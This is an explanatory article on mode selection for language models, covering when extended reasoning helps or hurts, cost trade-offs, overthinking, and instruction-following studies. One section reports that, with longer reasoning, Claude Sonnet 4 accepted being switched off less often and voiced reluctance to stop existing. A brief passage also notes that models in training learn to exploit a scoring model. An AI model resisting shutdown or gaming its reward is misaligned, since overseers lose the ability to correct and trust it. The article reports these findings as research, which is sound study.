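# When a deployed language model should reason at length and when it should answer directly

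## What extended reasoning is and who decides when it runs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. Extended reasoning is text that a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. In this text, which is often hidden from the user, the model restates the question, tries an approach, checks it and sometimes switches to another. Since late 2024, more and more models have been able to reason this way.

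Extended reasoning helps a great deal on some tasks. On others it adds delay and expense without improving the answer, and on a few it makes the answer worse. So for each request, a person or a piece of software has to decide whether the model reasons first and for how long, a choice called mode selection.

### One token after another

Models write in tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. As Zellinger and Thomson (2025) explain in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run takes roughly the same amount of computation. A model that has to answer at once therefore produces the first word of its answer after very little computation, and it cannot change that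 word later.

With reasoning on, the model generates reasoning tokens first, then bases its answer on both the question and those tokens. Its weights don't change. *ThinkJev* (2026), a paper on models that choose from a fixed list of options, shows how small the difference between the two modes can be. The prompt is identical in both modes up to the point where the reasoning starts, and the researchers read the answer at the same place, from the probabilities of the letters A, B and so on. They can therefore test the same model with reasoning on and off. This same-weights comparison is much better evidence about reasoning than a comparison of two different models.

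Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. With reasoning on, Claude first notes that it will use Euclid's algorithm and writes three divisions. 1071 is twice 462 with 147 left over, 462 is three times 147 with 21 left over, and 147 is exactly seven times 21. Claude then begins its reply and can copy the answer, 21, from its reasoning. With reasoning off, a reply might open with "The greatest common divisor is", and the next token has to be the number, with no written remainders to read it from. A strong model may well get 21 anyway. It could also write the divisions in the reply, which would remove much of the difference between the modes.

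OpenAI tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per request, which it hides and bills as output. A request can reach its token limit while the model is still reasoning, so that the developer pays and gets no visible answer. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) reports that reasoning tokens made up 94.7% of the bill in the median run with reasoning.

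### Training on answers that a program can check

Asking a model to work step by step helped even before models were trained to do it. The large gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The system sampled 16 attempts at each question, and a simple program compared each final answer with the known solution or, for code, ran the result against test cases. Training then made attempts that scored above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

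The reward depended on the final answer and the required format. Raschka (2026) points out in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that the content of the working was not rewarded. Over the training run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The average response also grew steadily longer, even though length was not rewarded, probably because attempts that included checking and backtracking reached the right answer more often, so training strengthened those habits.

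No such checker can tell whether a letter or a piece of advice is good. Guo and colleagues used another model to score answers to general requests. They found that a model in training learns to exploit this kind of scorer, so they used it only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. They also reported that the finished model still reasoned too much on simple questions.

Wani and colleagues found that the benefit of reasoning depends on the kind of task. They gathered 151 runs on seven benchmarks and divided the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, by the factor by which reasoning increased token use. Competition mathematics, programming and a test of following precise instructions scored high. Two hard tests that they class as knowledge recall, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, scored low, which they attribute to the model being unable to recover a fact it never learned by reasoning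 for longer. A low score often means that a small gain took many extra tokens, rather than that there was no gain. For closed models, the reasoning and non-reasoning versions may also differ in other ways. Still, whether each step depends on the one before seems a better guide to when a request needs extended reasoning than whether the request is hard.

### Who makes the choice

Some products let users choose how much the model reasons. In December 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, paying users could pick a thinking level from Instant upwards, with the top levels reserved for more expensive plans. Users know better than anyone else involved why they are asking, what they will do with the answer, and whether they can wait. But they rarely know how often the model fails on that type of question, with or without extended reasoning. Their choice also isn't always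 final, because ChatGPT may switch to another model once they reach a usage limit.

Developers who build on a model influence how much it reasons through an effort setting, a request parameter that guides the amount of reasoning without fixing it. They usually choose the setting before any request arrives, based on averages: error rates on a test set, the bill, the typical delay, and some idea of what a mistake costs the business. Unless their code changes the setting from one request to the next, it doesn't depend on the individual question. Developers also have fewer options than before. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject requests to turn reasoning off, so developers using those models can only choose between less reasoning and more.

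A router sends each request to one of several models or modes before any of them starts on an answer. In Zellinger and Thomson's definition, it bases this choice only on the query. The router is typically a small neural network that uses little compute compared with the models it chooses between. It can pick up patterns from many past requests, but it has no draft answer to inspect and can't account for stakes the user left unstated. ChatGPT's Auto function, a well-known example, switches from Instant to Thinking when it detects a more complex question, according to *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* from the news site The Decoder.

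The last possibility is adaptive reasoning, where the model decides request by request. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes Claude as weighing the complexity of each request and sometimes answering with no reasoning at all. The model has more information than a router, since it has the conversation, the developer's instructions, and the results of any tools it has used. It can also choose again after each tool result. But it has information about the consequences of an error only if someone has put that in the text, and only experiments can settle whether it can predict that a quick answer will be wrong.

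Turning on adaptive reasoning thus allows a model to reason but doesn't require it to. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026), a study of decision support in manufacturing, logged twelve runs of Claude Opus with reasoning enabled. The model used no reasoning tokens in any of them and did as well as before. It could already solve these tasks, so it was right to skip reasoning. Claude Sonnet, with a fixed budget of 8,192 tokens, used 200 to 600 on each of the harder tasks but was not correct more often.

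Instructions not to reason can fail too. Developers may add a sentence to the prompt asking for a direct answer, but the newer version of Anthropic's *Steering thinking* warns that in the company's tests this did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort and above. In practice, a user picks an effort level, the product turns it into a setting, and the model may still skip the reasoning.

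### When reasoning is worth its cost

Whoever decides, a model should reason at length when the expected reduction in harm from errors outweighs the added expense and delay. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) takes this rule from Russell and Wefald, who in 1991 defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the outcome minus the cost of computing. A system should stop computing and act when no further computation has a positive value.

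Zellinger and Thomson put the pieces into dollars. Each request costs the price of its tokens, plus the delay times a price per second, plus, if the answer is wrong, the price of an error. Comparing the two modes on that basis gives:

*price of an error × (error rate with reasoning off − error rate with reasoning on) > added token cost + price of a second × added seconds*

Suppose, for illustration, that reasoning adds 2 cents in tokens and 30 seconds of waiting, and that a minute of the user's time is worth 60 cents. Each request then costs 32 cents more. Suppose also that without reasoning, the model gets 10 out of 100 requests wrong on each of two tasks. On task A, reasoning corrects 7 of those errors but introduces 3 new ones, leaving 6 wrong. On task B, it corrects 3 and introduces 5, leaving 12 wrong.

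| Task | Wrong per 100, off → on | Price of an error | Error cost avoided per request | Added cost per request | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 → 6 | $5 | $0.20 | $0.32 | −$0.12 |
| A | 10 → 6 | $50 | $2.00 | $0.32 | +$1.68 |
| B | 10 → 12 | $5 | −$0.10 | $0.32 | −$0.42 |
| B | 10 → 12 | $50 | −$1.00 | $0.32 | −$1.32 |

Reasoning breaks even on Task A when an error costs $8, but it never breaks even on Task B because it increases errors there. The more an error costs on Task B, the more money reasoning loses. A question's importance justifies more reasoning only when reasoning is known to lower the error rate on that kind of question.

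The averages also don't show how many requests are right in one mode and wrong in the other. Task A has ten of these per hundred requests, although the net change is only four. A decider that could use reasoning only on the 7 requests where it helps would reduce the errors to 3, with 7 reasoning runs instead of 100. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) trains a component that selects questions by estimating corrections minus newly introduced errors. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses economic theory to reach a similar conclusion, that users get the full value of a reasoning mode only if they can direct it to the tasks where the fast mode is unreliable.

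On difficult mathematics questions, Zellinger and Thomson found that reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times more per query and took up to ten times as long, but were still the better choice if waiting cost nothing and a mistake cost more than a very small amount. They put that threshold at one cent in the summary and 20 cents in the detailed analysis. It rises to around $100 when a minute of waiting costs $10. They conclude that for meaningful work one should usually use the most powerful model available. That is sound advice for task A, but they compared different models rather than one model in two modes, and they tested them on mathematics, where reasoning reduces errors about as reliably as it does anywhere.

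The price of an error is also harder to estimate than the price of a token. Their sample calculation puts the cost of an error in a medical diagnosis at $333, based on the average malpractice payout and the chance that a mistake leads to a lawsuit. It excludes harm to patients who never sue.

### Two meanings of overthinking

Overthinking is reasoning beyond the point where it helps. Researchers use the word both for a model that uses a thousand tokens on an answer it reached after fifty and for a model that keeps reasoning until it abandons a correct answer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for instance, covers both under one heading. The two problems affect the decision rule differently, because wasted tokens raise the added cost, while lost answers shrink the reduction in errors and can make it negative.

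In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measured two kinds of overthinking separately, verbose and harmful. They cut off each piece of reasoning after every step, made the model answer from what it had so far, and noted where the right answer first appeared. They classed the reasoning after that point as verbose if the final answer was still right and harmful if it was wrong. Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 55.8% on the science questions of GPQA when it reasoned to its natural end. It would have scored 77.9% if it had stopped each time at the first correct answer.

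No real system can stop there, because finding that point requires the answer key. The gap is probably also inflated, since a model that wavers between two options gets credit for reaching the right one, even by luck. However, Caldarella and colleagues point out that harmful cases were more common on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, which is the reverse of what lucky guessing would produce. Although harmful overthinking was frequent, the same model did far worse without any reasoning, scoring only 37.0%.

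*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) similarly reports separate figures for the share of reasoning tokens after the best stopping point and the accuracy lost by continuing. Accuracy losses also appear between effort settings. Wani and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 1.7 points lower on GPQA Diamond at maximum effort than at high effort. The test has 198 questions, so the difference is three or four answers and could easily be chance. It is much weaker evidence than inverse scaling in test-time compute, where accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer.

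Cutting the reasoning short solves only one of these two problems. Caldarella and colleagues stopped models on image-based questions as soon as the answer had stayed the same for two steps. The average length fell from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but the share of questions on which a model reached the right answer and then lost it rose from 10.1% to 14.1%, possibly because some models were stopped on a wrong answer they would later have corrected.

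## Experiments in which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In 2024 most language models reasoned step by step only when prompted to. This usually helped, but researchers knew it made answers worse on some tasks, and they had no good way to predict which ones. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such tasks in psychology, which has studied several on which people do worse after putting their thoughts into words. They adapted six of these for language models.

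### Tasks on which deliberation also harms people

In one task, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow the same hidden rules and has to decide whether a new string follows them too. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People do worse at this task when they are asked to put their reasoning into words. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Six of the seven other models tested both ways also lost accuracy when they reasoned, by about 2 to 9 points. The study's largest reported loss, 36.3 points, is weaker evidence because it compares GPT-4o with a different model, o1-preview, whose reasoning the researchers could not turn off.

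In another task, models had to match a face to one of five pictures of people who all fit the same verbal description. All six models that could handle images did worse after reasoning, although one model's drop could be due to chance.

In one experiment, models learned labels for ten vehicles over repeated passes, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten vehicles, while the license plate identified each vehicle individually. When GPT-4o answered directly, it labeled all ten correctly after about three passes. When it reasoned first, it defaulted to the feature that worked for eight vehicles and still averaged only eight out of ten after 15 passes. It caught up once a prompt told it to match license plates.

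On the other three tasks, reasoning affected models differently from people. Explaining how two contradictory statements could both be true makes people worse at spotting the contradiction, but reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on one set of such questions from 53% to 94%. People choose badly among apartments when they deliberate over dozens of remembered details, while reasoning mostly helped models, which can reread the details. On a puzzle about tilting glasses of water, reasoning made no clear difference for models.

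Human failures are thus a rough guide at best, though better than picking tasks at random. Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and no sample had an average loss as large as the one in their own experiments. Reasoning seems riskiest where the answer depends on a pattern that is hard to put into words, or where a rule that is easy to state is slightly wrong.

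### Counting questions with distracting details

Those experiments mostly compared some reasoning with none. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy changes as reasoning gets longer. They tested nine models trained to reason: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

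In the simplest questions, the model has to count two things. One question starts with a board game and a video game. It then gives a 13% chance that they are imported and a 61% chance concerning who gave them as presents. A friend thinks there are very unlikely to be more than 38 games and believes the number is divisible by 2. The model must then give the total number of games. The answer is 2, as it is for all 5,000 questions of this type.

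With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4 replied that the opening words were enough to determine the answer, and answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 reasoning tokens, it reached 2 more than once but kept treating the percentages as clues, and finally multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26. The reply with reasoning off still included several lines of working, so this example compares brief working with long working.

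The experiments varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled set-up, the prompt gave the model a budget of reasoning tokens and required it to use them all. Budgets for Claude and the open models started at zero, with reasoning off, while OpenAI's models were run at their low, medium and high effort settings. Accuracy was averaged over all answers given under the same budget. In the natural set-up, the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis and mentioned no budget. Five answers to each question were sampled and ranked by length, and accuracy was then compared across ranks, from all the shortest answers to all the longest. Because every question supplied one answer to each rank, hard questions were not overrepresented among the long answers.

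Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% in both set-ups. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell much further, from 70% to 30%, on questions with five distractors, but only in the natural set-up. The R1 tested was a compressed version, so the original might score differently. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect, with a slight decline in the natural set-up. It also reasoned for less time on these questions than the other two models, which may have limited its decline.

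Half the questions used Python snippets rather than numbers as distractors. On these questions, Opus 4's accuracy dropped from near-perfect to around 80% as the requested reasoning budget grew. o3 started lower but improved with more reasoning, and R1 hardly changed.

In their written reasoning, models start on the irrelevant details, consider the simple answer, and then go back to the details. This suggests that they try to use everything in the prompt, which is sensible for exam questions, where numbers are usually there for a reason, and that more reasoning gives them more chances to find a use for irrelevant numbers. The subject of the distractor also matters. Inserted remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or the alignment of language models never lowered accuracy by more than about 2 points.

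A second explanation is that familiar framing misleads models. Gema and colleagues wrote 812 trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes. One describes a room where there is a 50.7% chance that two people share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models often began by naming the paradox and then applied its usual solution. OpenAI doesn't reveal its models' full reasoning, so the evidence for o3 is only indirect. o3 scored higher when extra distractors made the paradox harder to recognize, which is consistent with this explanation.

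### Predicting grades and solving logic puzzles

The grade task is closer to ordinary work than riddles with planted distractions are, since it uses real survey data on students. The model receives one student's daily hours of study, sleep, exercise and social life, along with gender and stress level, and predicts a grade from 0 to 10. Study time is by far the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation to the actual grades.

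One student in the data studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4, exercised for 9 and had a grade of 7.3. Claude Opus 4 predicted 7.2 with reasoning off. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, its reasoning was that so much exercise would exhaust the student, and it predicted 6.7. With 16,384 tokens, its reasoning repeated this argument in stronger terms, and it predicted 5. Across the data, the predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress as the budget grew. Each step of the argument is plausible, but the argument gives a lot of weight to things that barely matter in this group, much as GPT-4o did with the vehicle rule.

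Including 8 or 16 other students with their grades in the prompt largely fixed the problem. The models looked for the most similar students and based their predictions on them. All nine models became more accurate, and longer reasoning now hurt only o3-mini. However, the examples have to come from the right population. In a variant with artificial groups of students, examples from the student's own group reduced the typical error to between 0.2 and 0.25 grade points, while examples from another group left it at 1.2 to 1.5, and more reasoning didn't correct this.

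The third type of task was a set of 200 logic puzzles, in which dozens of clues determine who in a row of people has which hobby, sport or drink. The researchers estimated that even the largest puzzles need only about 6,400 tokens to solve without backtracking. In the natural set-up, all nine models were less accurate in their longer answers, although one would expect long reasoning to help when each deduction depends on earlier ones. In their shortest answers, the models tended to work through the clues in order, while in their longest they often tried every arrangement and doubted sound deductions. However, four models improved when the researchers requested larger reasoning budgets.

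The table lists the clear trends, meaning a change in accuracy of more than 2 points with confidence intervals that don't overlap or, for grades, a similarly clear change in the average error. All other combinations were flat or too noisy to show a clear trend. The paper's text and summary differ on a few combinations, such as R1 on the puzzles, and the table follows the summary.

| Task | Worse with a larger requested budget | Better with a larger requested budget | Worse in naturally longer answers |
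|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, numerical distractors | Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | o4-mini, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B | All except o3-mini and o3 |
| Counting, code distractors | Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | o3-mini, o4-mini, o3 | Sonnet 4, Opus 4 |
| Grades, no examples | Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini, R1 | Qwen3-32B | Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini |
| Grades, with examples | o3-mini | None | o3-mini |
| Logic puzzles | None | Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, o3-mini | All nine |

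On four standard sets of school-level arithmetic word problems, the accuracy of Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 stayed about the same whatever reasoning budget was requested in the prompt. One of the four sets contains irrelevant information, although of an easier kind than the planted probabilities. But the models used fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on these problems even when told to use more, so the result is weak evidence about how very long reasoning would affect accuracy on them.

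The researchers also tested nine tasks from an earlier competition that collected problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Scores on these tasks mostly stayed flat or improved with longer reasoning. Longer reasoning apparently brings different weaknesses than larger model size does, so a developer can't use one set of weaknesses to predict the other.

### Answers about being switched off

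Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of questions about attitudes relevant to the safety of advanced AI. One set has 953 questions about self-preservation. In a typical question, the model reads that its developers have built a better assistant and will unplug it, then chooses between a reply that accepts this and one that objects.

As the requested reasoning budget grew, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. Without reasoning, its replies tended to deny any feelings about being turned off, but with long reasoning they often described a reluctance to stop existing and questioned whether that reluctance was real or simulated.

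This is a finding about one model. On the same test, o3 moved slightly the other way, from 72% to 76%, and R1 stayed at 71–72%. Most of the other 14 sets showed flat or noisy trends for all models. The test also records which option a model picks in a hypothetical question, which may have little to do with how it would act during a real shutdown. Requiring a model to write thousands of tokens about its own feelings could well make it mention feelings more often. The results give fairly solid support to a narrower, practical conclusion that a safety test run with reasoning off may not predict the answers users get with reasoning on, so testers should cover the settings the product will use.

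### Confusion as a cause of both length and errors

All these numbers could be accurate even if long reasoning doesn't cause errors. A model that makes a mistake early in an attempt might reason at length because it is stuck, then answer incorrectly because it never recovers. The early mistake would then cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answer, and a shorter limit would do little good.

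The natural set-up compares five attempts at the same question. This removes differences between questions, but an attempt that goes wrong will still tend to be the longest of the five. R1's fall from 70% to 30% appears only in this set-up, so it is weak evidence that longer reasoning caused the errors.

The controlled set-up gives much better evidence about cause. The researchers choose the budget and average accuracy over all the answers given under it, regardless of how long each one ran. Confused attempts should be equally common under every budget unless the request for longer reasoning produces them. So when Opus 4 gets worse at counting as the budget rises, something about asking for longer reasoning is the cause.

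Length alone may not explain the loss of accuracy. The prompt includes an instruction in capital letters to use up the token budget, and an instruction to spend 16,000 tokens on counting two games implies that the answer isn't 2. The researchers partly addressed this with a third version of the prompt, which gives a budget but explicitly lets the model use less. The Claude models still lost accuracy on the counting questions with numerical distractors, so the instruction to use up the budget isn't the whole explanation, though a large budget may still hint that the question is hard.

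The logic puzzle results favor the skeptical view that longer reasoning does not itself lower accuracy. When models chose their own reasoning length, longer answers were less accurate for all nine, but no model clearly got worse when a larger budget was requested. Gema and colleagues suggest that models are poor at deciding how much to reason and that an explicit budget may help. A simpler explanation is that confused attempts are both longer and less accurate when models choose the length, whereas set budgets spread those attempts evenly across lengths.

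The two explanations can both be true. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had ten models attempt each of about 500 mathematics and science questions 16 times. For most models, the shorter attempts at a question were more often right, but this result is open to the same objection. The researchers also mapped each attempt as branching steps and measured the fraction of steps in branches the model had abandoned. This fraction predicted errors more reliably than length did.

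Feng and colleagues then tested whether the abandoned branches do any harm. Choosing the attempt with the smallest abandoned fraction out of 64 raised accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 10%, but this would work just as well if abandoned branches were only a sign of confusion. A second test gave stronger evidence. When they deleted the abandoned branches from reasoning that had led to wrong answers, accuracy rose substantially. A rejected idea remains part of the model's input and can still influence what follows, so the false starts that confusion produces cause further errors.

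This would help explain why Caldarella and colleagues found that stopping a model early was an unreliable remedy on image-based questions, since the false starts may already be in the text by then. It also suggests that length matters most on questions a model solves only some of the time. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by how often a model solves them. The model got easy questions right at almost any length and the hardest ones wrong at any length. On those in between, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as the model's average correct attempt, or slightly shorter. These are again correlations, but they suggest that the choice of reasoning setting affects accuracy most for this middle group.

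### Correct answers that models abandon

Researchers can also force a model to reason longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it is about to finish. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that accuracy rose at first with this method, then fell from 87.3% at an average of 1,100 tokens to 70.3% at 15,980. Because the researchers control the length, the fall can't be explained by models reasoning longer when they are confused. However, "Wait" also implies that the model's answer was wrong, so the fall probably overstates what happens when a model reasons at length without this intervention.

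Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, used the same method to follow individual answers as the budget grew. They ran two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, at 32 budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. R1-32B's accuracy rose from 28.2% at the smallest budget to 53.8% at 8,000 tokens and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. Accuracy for s1-32B peaked at 47.6% and fell to 45.8% at the largest budget. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, R1-32B peaked at 10,000 tokens.

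They also counted flips, meaning answers that change between right and wrong from one budget to the next. They report that changes from wrong to right are more common at small budgets, but changes from right to wrong outnumber them from about 7,000 tokens. This crossover came at around 2,000 tokens for easier problems and 8,000 for the hardest. They read 80 of the right-to-wrong flips and judged that in 54 the model had explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it.

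The flip counts don't fit the accuracy figures. From 12,000 tokens onward, Zhou and colleagues report 24 flips to a right answer and 79 to a wrong one, a net loss of 55 correct answers. But at 55.8% accuracy on 60 problems, the model had only about 33 correct answers to lose, and its accuracy fell by just 0.9 points. Even that fall shouldn't be possible, because the paper describes a single deterministic answer per problem at each budget, so accuracy could change only in steps of about 1.7 points.

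The large early gains and the flattening afterward are believable, and they matter for cost because going from 8,000 to 12,000 tokens raised accuracy by only two points. The evidence for the later decline is much weaker. In a check on attempts that ran past 8,000 tokens without being forced, accuracy also fell with length. But those attempts came mostly from harder problems, so the check can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

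Caldarella and colleagues provide better evidence that models abandon correct answers, because they checked the answer after every step of a single piece of reasoning. They analyzed 4,842 cases in which a model reached the right answer and then lost it. Most of these losses came from faulty logic or misread images, and only a few from arithmetic slips. This resembles the mistake with the 26 games, where the sum was correct but the problem didn't call for one.

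### Evidence from models of 2026

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a re-run of the counting, grade and puzzle tasks on this year's models. The 85–90% for Opus 4 and the 30% for R1 are results for 2025 models, and current models may not fail on the same items. Part of the original comparison can't be repeated on the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models that reject requests to turn reasoning off, although a tester could still compare low effort with high. A re-run would also be better with new questions, because the old ones are public and a model trained on them could have learned to answer 2.

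Reasoning can still lower scores on related tests. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on the individual characters of a text, compares the same Qwen3.6-27B weights with reasoning on and off. With four worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 0.952 without reasoning and 0.886 with it. With one example, the scores were 0.899 and 0.819. Answers in the wrong format don't explain the gap, and much of the drop was in recognizing palindromes. Another open model, Gemma4-31B, did about equally well in both modes. The paper suggests that written reasoning interferes with tasks a model has already mastered, but it doesn't test that explanation.

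In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense questions, the effect of reasoning depended on the type of question. Reasoning helped when the literal reading was misleading and the model had to work out what a speaker meant. It lowered accuracy on some questions about everyday physics and on trick questions about the scope of a word, where the model sometimes abandoned a correct first answer while reasoning. A product that turns reasoning on for all "common sense" requests would therefore become more accurate on some of them and less accurate on others.

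*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people know or believe. Longer reasoning was associated with wrong answers, though this alone could again be because models reason longer when they are confused. But capping the number of reasoning tokens reduced the failures. The best results came from a moderate amount of reasoning that varied with the question.

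## Following instructions with reasoning on and off

Many requests set rules for the form of a reply as well as its content, such as using at most 200 words, avoiding commas, or returning only valid JSON, a data format that other software reads. A reply that breaks such a rule can be useless even if everything in it is true. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models and found that reasoning usually made them follow rules less well, though one might expect thinking about the rules first to help.

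The IFEval test set has 541 prompts, each with one to three rules from 25 types, and a program checks every rule. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions that combine rules, for example by making one depend on another. Each model answered both sets once directly and once with a prompt that told it to think step by step about the constraints first. The weights stayed the same, but the prompt changed along with the reasoning.

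In an earlier version of the study, 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval when they reasoned. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, Llama-3.1-70B from 85.6% to 77.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 79.5%. DeepSeek-V3 lost only 0.9 points. Every model lost accuracy on ComplexBench, with a drop of 10 points for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.1 for DeepSeek-V3.

Most of these models were not trained to reason at length and reasoned only because the prompt told them to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a built-in reasoning mode, and turning it on lowered its score by 0.4 points on IFEval and 0.8 on ComplexBench. The large losses are therefore weak evidence about models with built-in reasoning.

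### A hotel advertisement without commas

One IFEval prompt asks for a half-page magazine advertisement for a hotel booking product and bans commas from the response. Its last sentence tells the model to repeat the entire request above before answering, and contains a comma after the word "answer".

With reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet copied the request as far as the ban on commas, left out the last sentence, and wrote the advertisement. The reply passed both checks. With reasoning on, the model wrote twice in its reasoning that it should avoid commas, but then copied the last sentence too, including its comma. The advertisement had no commas, so the copied comma alone broke the rule.

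Li and colleagues explain the failure by saying that the model focused on structure and neglected a simple rule. The text better fits a narrower explanation, that the model applied the rule to words it composed but not to words it copied.

A second example raises doubts about the scoring. The prompt asks for an Italian haiku without commas. With reasoning on, Claude wrote one, but Li and colleagues counted it as a failure because the reasoning contained commas. Elsewhere they describe grading only the answer, so this may be an isolated slip. If it isn't, some of the reported losses would not affect users, who see only the haiku. Scores can differ greatly depending on which text is graded. *ReasonIF* (2025) reports that six reasoning models followed 57.3% of rules about their answers but only 15.6% of rules about the reasoning itself.

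### A small average and many flips

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) compares five sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, using the same weights in both modes. To turn reasoning off, the software inserts an empty reasoning block before the answer and leaves the wording of the request unchanged. Only the final answer is scored, and it passes if it follows every rule in the prompt.

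With reasoning on, the pass rate fell by between 0.55 points, for the 14B model, and 3.52 points, for the 1.7B model. Yet 10% to 20% of prompts flipped between pass and fail. For Qwen3-14B, the percentages convert to these counts:

| | Passes with reasoning on | Fails with reasoning on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passes with reasoning off** | 385 | 29 | 414 |
| **Fails with reasoning off** | 26 | 101 | 127 |
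| **Total** | 411 | 130 | 541 |

With reasoning on, the model failed 29 prompts it had passed with reasoning off, and passed 26 it had failed. The net loss of three prompts, or 0.55 percentage points, could easily be chance, but the result changed on 55 prompts, or one in ten. A developer who compared only the averages would miss these changes and conclude that the setting hardly matters for this model.

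Some of the 55 would probably also flip if the same mode ran twice. Senthil Kumar tried to repair flips by copying internal values, computed while the model read the prompt, from the mode that passed into the mode that failed. This produced a passing reply in 14% to 58% of attempts, depending on the model and the kind of rule, and the layer the values came from made little difference. But the two prompts are identical up to the empty block, and a model of this type computes the values for each token only from that token and earlier ones. The copied values should therefore have matched the ones they replaced. The most likely explanation is that many flips are unstable and can reverse after tiny numerical differences.

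Test conditions can even change whether reasoning raises or lowers the average score. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), reasoning raised the IFEval score of each of the same five models, by 0.6 to 4.3 points. Senthil Kumar's scores are lower both with and without reasoning. One possible reason is that Senthil Kumar always used the most probable next token, which may work poorly for long reasoning.

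Turning reasoning off does not remove it completely. According to *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), models with both modes still use some reflective phrases with reasoning off, and they write longer replies than models trained only to answer directly.

### Rules that gain and rules that lose

Senthil Kumar sorted the 25 types of rule by how reasoning affected them in Qwen3. Nine types, labeled precision, consistently got worse, and their pass rate fell by 8.5 points. They include avoiding commas, writing only in lowercase, ending on an exact phrase and repeating the request. Five types, labeled planning, mostly improved, and their pass rate rose by 5.3 points. They involve keeping track of the whole reply, for example its word count or how often a letter appears. The other eleven types showed no stable pattern.

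The groups come from the Qwen3 results, so the split in Qwen3 is partly built in, and other models provide a better test. Senthil Kumar applied the same groups to four of Tencent's Hunyuan models. All four improved on planning rules, by 10.6 to 20.1 points, and got worse on precision rules, by 5.3 to 9.6 points. Their overall pass rates stayed level or rose, so the split is more consistent across these models than the average effect.

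A single stray character breaks a precision rule, and a longer reply has more places where one can appear. Replies were on average 11 to 67 words longer with reasoning on. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of replies with similar lengths, the loss on precision rules shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. These pairs aren't a random sample, but much of the loss seems to come from longer replies.

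A model can also plan how to follow a rule and still break it badly. One prompt asked for a form for evaluating an employee named Clarissa, with the letter i appearing fewer than six times. Qwen3-4B counted the letter word by word in its reasoning and ended its reply with a note that the total was 5. The actual total was 69, and the model's final count had covered only the headings. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model planned in its reasoning to avoid commas but used them in its answer. Further training on following instructions made the reasoning and the answer more consistent.

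Li and colleagues read all 541 IFEval cases and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench, and reached different conclusions from Senthil Kumar about which rules suffer. In their account, reasoning helped with formats such as JSON and with unusual wording rules, including an exact ending without a final period. It hurt when models exceeded word limits, used capitals where the rules required lowercase, or added an explanation that the rules excluded. Senthil Kumar found that reasoning hurt exact endings and helped with word counts. Within a single type of rule, reasoning fixes some responses and breaks others, so the pass rates for each type are better evidence than individual examples.

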